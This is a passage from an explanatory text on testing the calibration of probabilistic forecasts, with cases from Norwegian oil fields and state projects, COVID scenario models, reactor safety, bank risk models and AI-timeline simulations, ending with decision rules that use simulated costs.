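score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses it

Here α is the probability left outside the range, 0.1 for a 90% range, and lower scores are better. The outage range is $7.3 million wide, so it scores 7.3 if the loss falls inside. A loss of $9.0 million falls $1.2 million outside the range, which raises the score to 7.3 + 20 × 1.2, or about 31. A narrower range of $1 million to $4 million would score 3 for a loss of $3 million but 103 for a loss of $9.0 million.

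A forecaster can't expect to improve this score by reporting a range they don't believe. Raising the top of the range by a dollar always adds a dollar to the score, but it subtracts twenty dollars whenever the loss exceeds the top. On average, the two effects balance when the chance of exceeding the top is 5%, so the best choice for the top is the value the forecaster believes is the 95th percentile. Statisticians call such a score proper. The continuous ranked probability score is also proper, and it covers the whole distribution. It is the average distance between the runs and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of runs.

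### How many forecasts a fair check needs

If ten 90% ranges are calibrated and independent, the chance of two misses or more is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26%

so two misses in ten are no reason to distrust a forecaster. Four or more would be, because the chance of that is only 1.3%. But the mildly overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 74% of the time would also miss four or more only a quarter of the time. Ten questions will usually fail to expose such an expert. With 50 questions and a limit of nine misses, a calibrated forecaster fails 2.5% of the time and this expert 87% of the time.

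Those figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If one faulty update causes outages at 50 sites, the 50 loss forecasts can all miss for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The forecaster also has to record every range before the outcome is known, and nobody can later drop the ones that missed.

The check also has to account for the percentile at which the budget was set. NASA has historically budgeted its missions at about the 20% confidence level, according to Bitten (2017). At that level, four missions in five should overrun even if the cost estimates are perfect. NASA now budgets for a 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the schedule. If cost and schedule were independent, each would need a confidence of about 84%.

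### Oil fields

Companies that want to develop an oil field off Norway must send the government a production forecast for each year, with a mean, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile. For *Production Forecasting* (2020), Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained these confidential forecasts for fields approved between 1995 and 2017. They could compare the forecast range for the first four years with actual production for 32 fields. They aligned the forecast and actual start dates, so delays don't count as misses.

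| | Calibrated forecasts | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Production below the 10th percentile | 10% | 59% |
| Production below the median | 50% | 84% |
| Production below the 90th percentile | 90% | 90% |
| Production inside the 80% range | 80% | 31% |

Nearly all the outcomes outside the forecast ranges fell below them, and about 30% of the fields produced less than half of the mean forecast. So the forecasts were optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow.

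The four-year ranges may be too narrow partly because of how Bratvold and colleagues calculated them. They added the variances of the yearly forecasts, which treats the years as independent, but a poor reservoir is likely to produce less than forecast every year. If the four years were equally uncertain and their errors perfectly correlated, the correct range would be twice as wide. The early government guidelines also didn't specify which percentiles the low and high figures should represent.

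Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, repeated the exercise with 71 fields and, for most of them, the companies' own ranges for cumulative production. After two years, less than 30% of outcomes were inside the 80% range. From the fourth year to the tenth, the share was around 50%, which is better than 31% but still far from 80%.

Bratvold and colleagues rule out bad luck as the reason the forecasts were so optimistic, since luck would also produce good surprises. The remaining explanations are honest overconfidence and deliberate exaggeration to get projects approved. They suspect exaggeration played a part because the forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a field needs higher production to look profitable. This evidence is weak because they compared oil prices with a smoothed curve of the errors, and two smooth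 curves can match by accident. A later study of 71 fields, *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, tested oil prices, field size and reservoir complexity and found that they did not explain the bias.

Selection could also explain some of the optimism. If companies develop the fields with the best-looking forecasts, they will pick many whose forecasts are too high by chance, even if every engineer is honest and the errors across all candidate fields average zero.

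Probabilistic production forecasts were as optimistic in 2017 as in 1996, even though research papers on the subject increased by more than 600% between 1995 and 2017 and companies adopted the methods. The forecasts improved until about 2008, then got worse again.

### Public projects

Norway's large state projects have a better record. Since 2000, outside consultants have had to review the projects' cost estimates. Each project gets a target at the 50th percentile of the simulated cost and a budget at about the 85th, so about 15% of projects should exceed their budgets. That is about two projects in every 13, according to a government letter published by the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget, 2025).

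Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, reports that 58% of 111 finished projects exceeded the target and 27% exceeded the budget. If the simulations were accurate, about 50% would exceed the target and 15% the budget. Assuming the projects are independent, chance could easily explain the difference for the target, but it would produce such a large difference for the budget less than once in a thousand times. The median estimates were therefore about right, but the simulations gave too little probability to large overruns. Volden also finds that cost control is getting worse.

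The way officials set budgets explains some of the gap. Under the rules in the Norwegian government's *The State Project Model*, they set the budget at the 85th percentile minus the value of the cuts that the project could make if costs rise. A project that doesn't make those cuts has less than an 85% chance of staying within budget.

More recently, the state's building agency, Statsbygg (2026), reported that 15 of the 16 projects it finished in 2025 stayed within budget. The chance of a result at least that good would be 28% if the true overrun rate were 15%, and 4.5% if it were 27%. The result is encouraging for Statsbygg, but it covers only one year at one agency, and projects finished in the same year face similar building costs.

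A budget that projects rarely exceed may be too generous. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, found that outside review had reduced overruns on Norwegian roads but hadn't made the road authorities' estimates more accurate. The authorities had started to overestimate systematically. A check should count outcomes that fall below the simulated range as well as those above it, because an oil company that wants approval has a reason to promise too much, and an agency that fears criticism for overruns has a reason to promise too little.

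The coverage figures also start late in a project's life, when the final range is set. Before then, estimates have often risen by tens of per cent during planning, according to Welde, Aass and Haaskjold in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (2025). A politician who chose a project based on its first estimate could therefore see a large increase that the coverage figures leave out. Since 2017, projects have needed a formal cost target during planning. In a sample of 20 projects, the estimates at the end of planning averaged only 3% above that target.

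Ranges can have good coverage overall and still not be useful for comparing projects. *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) examined 69 large Norwegian state projects and found the ranges reasonably well calibrated overall, but projects with wider ranges did not turn out to be more uncertain. The analysts seem to have known how risky a typical project was but not which ones were riskier, so a standard range for every project might have done as well.

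### Wrong scenarios and wrong models

A projection based on a scenario can miss because the scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about what would follow from it. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is one of the few projects where researchers have tried to separate these two kinds of error. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections of weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths. In each round, four to nine research teams made projections, nearly always for four scenarios that differed in such things as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread.

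Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, first compared the scenarios with actual events. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. They discarded the weeks after that point and, for the remaining weeks, kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. Most of the misses in this subset should come from errors in the models rather than the scenarios.

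| 95% ranges | Median coverage of single models | Coverage of the combined projection |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

Even when the scenarios were roughly right, real outcomes fell outside a typical team's ranges more than half the time. For example, two rounds of projections in the summer of 2021 included realistic assumptions about how easily the Delta variant spread, but still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than the models assumed and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low.

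Combining the teams' forecasts nearly doubled the coverage. After leaving out the highest and lowest values, the Hub averaged the teams' probabilities, much as an analyst pools runs from several scenarios. If one team expects 90 to 110 admissions and another expects 190 to 210, the pooled range runs from about 90 to 210, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging the ends of the ranges instead would give 140 to 160, which is as narrow as either team's range and contains numbers that neither team expected.

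Errors in the scenarios can't be cleanly separated from errors in the models. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the most realistic scenarios didn't give the best projections, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. A better test would be to rerun the old models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred. The Hub's nearly 1.8 million projections are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they all concern one country in one pandemic, and a single new variant could make thousands of them miss together.

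### Failures that happen together

Simulations of very rare events have hardly any outcomes to check against. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Its central estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 years of reactor operation, with an upper limit of one in about 3,000 years.

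In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis said it couldn't tell whether these probabilities were too high or too low, but judged the error bounds to be "greatly understated". It blamed a shortage of data, some doubtful statistical procedures, and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause. Suppose each of two safety valves fails once in 1,000 uses. Both fail once in a million uses if their failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if they always fail together. For cases like this the study used the geometric mean of the two limits, here about one in 32,000, rather than a measured rate.

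In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after roughly 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. The study's central estimate gives a 2% chance of at least one such accident by then, and its upper limit gives 12%. The accident is therefore consistent with Lewis's judgement that the bounds were too narrow, but one event isn't enough to confirm it.

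Banks can check their risk models against results every trading day. A common measure is the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three days a year. Under the rules of the time, regulators became suspicious after five such days in a year and presumed the model was wrong after ten. If a model were calibrated and days were independent, a bank would reach ten in about three years out of 10,000. The Swiss bank UBS had 29 in 2007. In August of that year, David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." If prices followed a bell curve with the assumed spread, nobody would ever see even one such day. The models relied heavily on price movements from calm years, and a bell curve gives extreme movements very little probability.

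Rating agencies also simulated losses on bonds backed by pools of mortgages and other debt. Standard & Poor's estimated a 0.12% chance that a top-rated collateralised debt obligation, a common type of these bonds, would default within five years. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 28% did. The simulations allowed for some correlation between defaults, but far too little for a nationwide fall in house prices. Incentives may also have mattered, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. One housing crash caused most of the defaults, so they don't count as many independent tests, but such a large gap is still hard to excuse.

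### Ranges built from past errors

An analyst who doesn't trust the simulated range can replace it with one based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Kaack, Apt and colleagues tested this in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), using the yearly outlook of the US Energy Information Administration. The outlook gives a central projection and several scenarios, all without probabilities. Across 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales, the range from the lowest scenario to the highest contained only 14% of the actual values.

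The agency never said how often its scenarios should contain the real outcome, so this is not a calibration failure in the usual sense. Most of the scenarios change only one or two assumptions at a time. Still, the 14% shows that the highest and lowest scenarios are not reliable limits on what could happen.

The simplest version of the alternative works like this:

1. Compare each past projection with what happened. For prices, use the logarithm of the ratio between them, and for other quantities use the percentage error.
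2. Group the errors by how far ahead the projection looked.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of each group.
4. Draw a bell curve with that standard deviation around the new projection.

For example, the 2016 outlook projected the price of natural gas in 2020. Errors in past projections that far ahead had a standard deviation of 0.608 on the logarithmic scale. The 90% range therefore runs from the projected price divided by 2.7 to the projected price multiplied by 2.7, where 2.7 is exp(1.645 × 0.608).

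Kaack and colleagues built such ranges from outlooks published up to 2002 and tested them on later ones. The bell curves scored better than the scenarios on the continuous ranked probability score for all 18 quantities. But correcting the central projection for its past bias mostly made it worse. Outlooks that had been too high for years could be too low for the next few, so the size of past errors was a better guide than their direction.

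The oil field forecasts kept missing in the same direction, so a correction helped. Nesvold and Bratvold tried two kinds. One replaces the company's production profile and range with an estimate based on the production histories of 19 abandoned fields. It gives more weight to fields of similar size and scales the result to the amount of oil the company expects to recover. The low and high figures are 0.4 and 1.6 times the mean.

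The other method multiplies the company's forecast by factors calculated from the errors in earlier forecasts. In the early years of a field, the factor for the mean was between 0.7 and 0.9. An expected 10 million cubic metres of oil would become roughly 8 million, with an 80% range of about 3 to 12 million. Nesvold and Bratvold repeatedly calculated the factors from nine-tenths of the fields and tested them on the rest. Both methods raised coverage from around 50% or less to about the intended 80%. The corrected forecasts also passed the test for evenly spread probability integral transforms, which the companies' own forecasts had clearly failed.

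Applying correction factors to the companies' mean alone worked about as well as applying them to the mean and both percentiles, so the companies' ranges added almost nothing. Similarly, the widths of the Norwegian cost ranges didn't show which projects were risky. Even the corrected forecasts scored only slightly better than the forecast based on abandoned fields, which requires no geological modelling beyond the estimate of recoverable oil.

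A harder test used only fields that started production by 2013 to correct forecasts for those that started later. The corrected ranges were still much better than the companies' own, but production fell well short of the corrected means, and too many fields produced less than the 10th percentile. The newer forecasts were even more optimistic than the old ones, so a correction based on the old errors was too small.

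An organisation that has made only a few forecasts can still use their errors if it allows for the small sample. Suppose it has five earlier forecasts of outage losses, and the logarithms of the ratios between actual and forecast losses average zero with a standard deviation of 0.9. With five records, the standard deviation is multiplied by 2.34, so the 90% range extends by a factor of exp(2.34 × 0.9), or 8.2, either side of the median. The range would run from $0.24 million to $16 million instead of $0.51 million to $7.8 million.

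## What happens when the process being forecast is changing?

Corrections based on older oil fields were too small for newer ones because the companies' forecasts had become more optimistic. Any simulation built on past records has this weakness when the rates or rules of the process it describes change.

Suppose the organisation's equipment is ageing, and outages have become 10% more common every year for twenty years. The log contains 16 outages, or 0.8 a year, which matches the example's best guess of 4 in the next five years. An analyst who treats the rate as constant would calculate a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 6.0 for the expected number of outages in those five years. But if the growth continues, the expected number is 11.5. More simulation runs wouldn't correct this error, and older records would make the estimate worse, because outages were even rarer before the log began.

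### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to give recent records more weight. If a record's weight halves with every two years of age, the estimate rises from 4 outages to 7.0. This is still too low, because a weighted average describes the past. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, from twenty years to 5.8 by the formula for reweighted runs. Halving the weight with every year of age raises the estimate to 7.8 but cuts the effective sample size to three years.

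A regime-switching model assumes the process jumps between a few states, each with its own rate. Economists have used such models since the 1980s to tell recessions from expansions. Suppose outages occur 0.5 times a year in a calm state and twice a year in a bad one. Each year there is a 10% chance of moving from calm to bad and a 30% chance of moving back. In each run, the computer draws the state for every year and then the outages. The expected number of outages over the next five years is 3.9 if the organisation is in the calm state now and 5.9 if it is in the bad one. Twenty years of records would typically contain only three switches, so the analyst would have to estimate each switching probability from one or two events. The method also assumes the process keeps returning to conditions it has been in before.

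When the rate has a trend, the analyst can fit one and draw its steepness at random. With only 16 outages, the 90% range for the growth rate runs from 2% to 19% a year, even if the best estimate is exactly right. The expected number of outages in the next five years could then be from 4.9 to 27. The shape of the trend is uncertain too. The outage rate might stop growing and stay at today's level, which gives 8.5 outages, or it might drop back to its old average, which gives 4. The computer can pick one of these shapes at the start of each run, but the analyst can't estimate their probabilities from the log, because the shapes differ only in the future.

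An analyst can also include a chance of a break, such as a move to another company's data centre. If there has been no break in twenty years, Laplace's rule gives a 19% chance of at least one in the next five, as it did for the fire. Runs with a break draw the loss from a separate and usually much wider distribution. The organisation has no records from after a break, so that distribution has to come from judgement or other organisations' data.

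### Forecasting when AI will automate AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. Since April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project has published simulations of this process and revised them in public, so outsiders can see what went wrong and why.

The first simulation accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates.

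The forecasts concern several milestones, so a date for one can't be compared directly with a date for another.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated Coder | The company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
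| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The April 2025 simulation forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long software tasks take people and which of those tasks an AI can complete. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecasters estimated how fast this horizon was doubling and how long it would have to be for a superhuman coder. They drew these and other inputs from lognormal distributions and recorded when each run reached the required horizon. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland's was 10 years.

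### A curve that always reaches infinity

In about 40% of the runs, every doubling of the horizon took the same amount of time, apart from any speed-up the model added for AI-assisted research. In roughly another 40%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal reviewed the code in mid-2025 and found that two important inputs never varied, as described in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and the shortening was always exactly 10%, so the range of outcomes included no uncertainty about either.

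The fixed 10% has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, the second takes 0.9T₀ and the third 0.81T₀, so n doublings take

t = T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T₀/0.1. The central estimate of T₀ was 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

To get the horizon at time t, solve the equation for n and double the starting horizon H₀ that many times:

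H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ = H₀ (1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.58)

The exponent, ln 2 / ln 0.9, is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/0.1 and the bracket equals zero. The starting level, H₀, only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect when this happens. After that date the formula gives complex numbers, as titotal found for 2030.

The table shows how many months the central curve takes with different amounts of shortening. It assumes 2,000 working hours per year and excludes any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

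| Shortening per doubling | Until 1.5-month tasks | Until 10-year tasks | Until an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Without shortening, Lifland's requirement takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's. With 10% shortening, it takes less than 8 months longer, so the 80-fold difference between their requirements hardly matters. The forecast depends heavily on the shortening, but the write-up gave little evidence for 10%, and a graph caption on the AI 2027 website gave the figure as 15%.

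A Reddit user called mambo-12345 reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings. On the central curve with 10% shortening, these delay reaching the required 1.5-month horizon by only 15 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, they would take 13 years. This difference is probably why the median moved much more than the most likely date.

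Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. By titotal's account, Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms, disagreed on matters of method, and promised several changes to the write-up. The forecasters also said they preferred a second model, which depends less on the curve because it adds steps after the time horizon. Lifland released a version in June 2025 in which the shortening was uncertain and the second model's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. This didn't satisfy titotal, because the second model still contained the curve. The write-up of that model also described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the fit.

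The curve can be defended as an approximation that only has to hold for a few years, until AI reaches the required horizon. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, since nobody proposed starting there. But the forecast still depends on how quickly the doublings shorten over those few years, and METR's 11 data points couldn't settle that. titotal fitted two curves to the data almost equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six plausibly defensible curves. Five met Lifland's requirement between 2026 and 2035, and the sixth levelled off and never met it.

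Running the model backwards was another way to test it. The April 2025 simulation included a formula for how much AI speeds up AI research, and titotal applied it to earlier years. The formula implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. The forecasters could have found this inconsistency without new data.

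### More modelling, less modelling

In December 2025, a new simulation, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later. This shift came mostly from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence. In a comment on the project's blog, one of the forecasters said their own forecast had moved about two years, from 2027 to 2029, and that they looked forward to comparing the model's speed-ups with real data.

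Changing the equations shifted the results by several years, which gives some idea of the model error in the first simulation. April's outcome ranges couldn't include that error because every run used the old equations.

The December model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa thought that was too many and built a model with eight, which METR published in February 2026 under the title *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected most to the December model's parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The April simulation had fixed essentially the same quantity at 10%.

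Kwa left out time horizons. If AI does a share f of the research tasks and people do the rest, the researchers work 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Kwa assumed f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The share then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. Kwa drew the inputs from triangular distributions and got a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research and development, a milestone that doesn't exactly match any of the AI Futures Project's.

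The smaller model is easier to understand and criticize, but it still extrapolates a long way. With Kwa's range for the steepness of the S-curve, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between a 1,000-fold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa also assumes that capabilities don't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. That assumption removes the troublesome parameter by taking a side in the dispute about it. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses and says the whole model took about 15 hours.

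The model probably can't be tested on older data either. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so earlier records contain almost no evidence about the effect the model is meant to predict. The same is true of any process that has only just begun to change.

### The revisions of 2026

The next update concerned how much weight to give recent data. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. In titotal's view, a forecaster should estimate the long-term trend, because a fast year may be noise.

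The AI Futures Project based its forecast on the recent pace. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. This was a reasonable response to new data. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after a new model impressed him, a judgment that is harder for others to check.

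In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their original AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised this figure to 75%.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of forecasting the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20, and that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months. In a simple version of the extrapolation, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift was really 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered possible, the same calculation gives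 the spring of 2030.

The team was encouraged that the two new methods and the time-horizon method gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods and the rest of the model was the same. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. The forecasters also disagreed strongly about the Automated Coder.

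| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

These dates include personal adjustments to the simulated results. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Lifland had done the same in April 2025, when the simulated median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and Lifland's own median was 2030. Halstead lowered the simulated probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Such adjustments are a crude allowance for model error. The forecasts also assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible.

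### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The data on speed-ups arrived less than three months later. After eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, METR staff published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

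The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

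Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR didn't publish that number, but it is close to what 80% of the measured increase would give (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If progress was only 1.4 times as fast overall, the same calculation gives 1.32.

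In the August simulation, fewer than 4% of runs reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. The team then used Monte Carlo filtering to keep only the runs that matched that speed-up. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That is nearly two years earlier than Kokotajlo's August forecast, which gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. (His median of November 2027 was for the Automated Coder, a different milestone.) When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up in those runs had been growing more slowly.

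The filtered result should be treated cautiously because matching runs to 1.7 treats METR's uncertain estimate as exact. Smaller speed-ups were far more common in the simulation, so allowing for that uncertainty would bring back many slower runs and probably move the median later.

The bigger problem is that filtering keeps the equations and changes only the inputs, when the equations may have caused the surprise. Suppose there was a 10% chance in August that the equations were badly wrong, and that in that case a speed-up of 1.7 or more had a 30% chance of occurring instead of 4%. Observing one would raise the probability that the equations were wrong to

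(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 45%

The filtered runs can't be trusted much if there is nearly an even chance that the model behind them is broken.

Besides filtering, the team tried several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. They listed possible reasons for the model's failure, including wrong inputs and wrong equations, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. All the team members now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

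### Objections to the 2027 dates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first, but soon had doubts about the conclusions people drew from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to do this when its researchers become more productive. In one published model, doubling this computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

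Tadepalli also compares surveys at Anthropic and OpenAI. In informal polls, Anthropic researchers reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models instead of an older one, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. From OpenAI's results, Tadepalli calculates that AI makes research work only about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. OpenAI's question seems better than asking for a multiple, because people have to think about what they would lose. But the answers came from OpenAI's staff, so they can't show that Anthropic's speed-up was small.

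METR's evidence also concerns only AI research. The last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI, may depend on skills that are much harder to test and train. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) explores this with a model derived from the AI Futures Project's. One such skill is judging whether research has real value, and nobody has measured how quickly AI is improving at it. In the model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at this skill as quickly as at more easily tested research skills, and in February 2029 if it improves six times more slowly.

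Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predict, so the real delay could be longer.

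Not everyone who finds the news alarming accepts the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and points out that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates.

### Do such models mislead?

In titotal's view, most readers of *AI 2027* saw a gripping story and impressive graphs, and some made major life decisions because of them, but very few looked at the code. One widely shared graph, which members of the team used to compare new AI models with their prediction, didn't come from the simulation. Lifland checked the curve against actual runs and found that it wasn't representative. A simulation can make a guess look like a measurement, and titotal prefers plans that work under a wide range of futures to plans that depend on a date.

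The models are defensible because people could see their mistakes. The code was public, so a stranger on Reddit could test the starting horizon. The team later treated the shortening as uncertain, and Kwa could identify the parameter that mattered most. The August simulation put the probability of a 1.7 speed-up below 4%, so it was clear in November that the simulation had done badly. An expert who had said that AI would probably speed up research somewhat could have claimed to be right.

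But correcting a model doesn't necessarily make its dates reliable. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the same question, charted the team's median forecasts for when a superhuman coder would arrive. The medians drifted later during 2025, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved back toward earlier dates. Movement in both directions suggests the team was responding to evidence, which is to its credit, but anyone who had planned around one of the medians would have had to change plans within months.

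On balance, these simulations have been more useful for finding out what the forecasts depend on than for predicting when anything will happen. Outsiders learned that the results depend heavily on how the time horizon grows, which nobody could measure well, but they still couldn't tell whether to expect an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2031. Titotal's criticism is strongest where the team presented a date or a graph without making this limitation clear.

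As of December 2026, the forecasts for 2027 are unresolved. If a superhuman AI researcher appears that year, that will be evidence for the November update, though several simple extrapolations also pointed to 2027. If none appears, the model may be wrong, or companies or governments may have slowed development. The forecasts assume no such slowdown, so they would remain untested if one occurred.

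## How should a decision be made from the results?

A simulation gives a range of possible costs for each option. These ranges usually overlap, so the organisation needs a decision rule to choose between the options. Some rules treat the simulated probabilities as accurate. When nobody trusts those probabilities, the organisation can use a rule that doesn't need them.

### Rules that use the probabilities

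The simplest rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Outages cost $2.82 million on average, so an organisation following this rule buys the backup system at $2.5 million but not at $3.5 million. The rule suits a large organisation even if it buys only one such system, because such an organisation makes many other decisions of about the same size. At $2.5 million, the system costs more than it saves in 61% of runs, but a hundred independent purchases with the same odds would lose money overall only about one time in eight.

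That doesn't help an organisation that a single bad result could bankrupt. Suppose a loss of $7 million would be enough. The chance of such a loss is 6.5% without the system and zero with it. If the organisation set a limit of 5% on the chance of ruin and chose the cheapest option that met it, it would buy the system even at $3.5 million.

The weakness of this rule is that it relies on the tail of the distribution, which the analyst knows least about. If the range for the hours is a factor of 2 either side of the median instead of 3, the chance of ruin falls to 2.6% and the organisation no longer has to buy. With a factor of 5, the chance of ruin is 13%.

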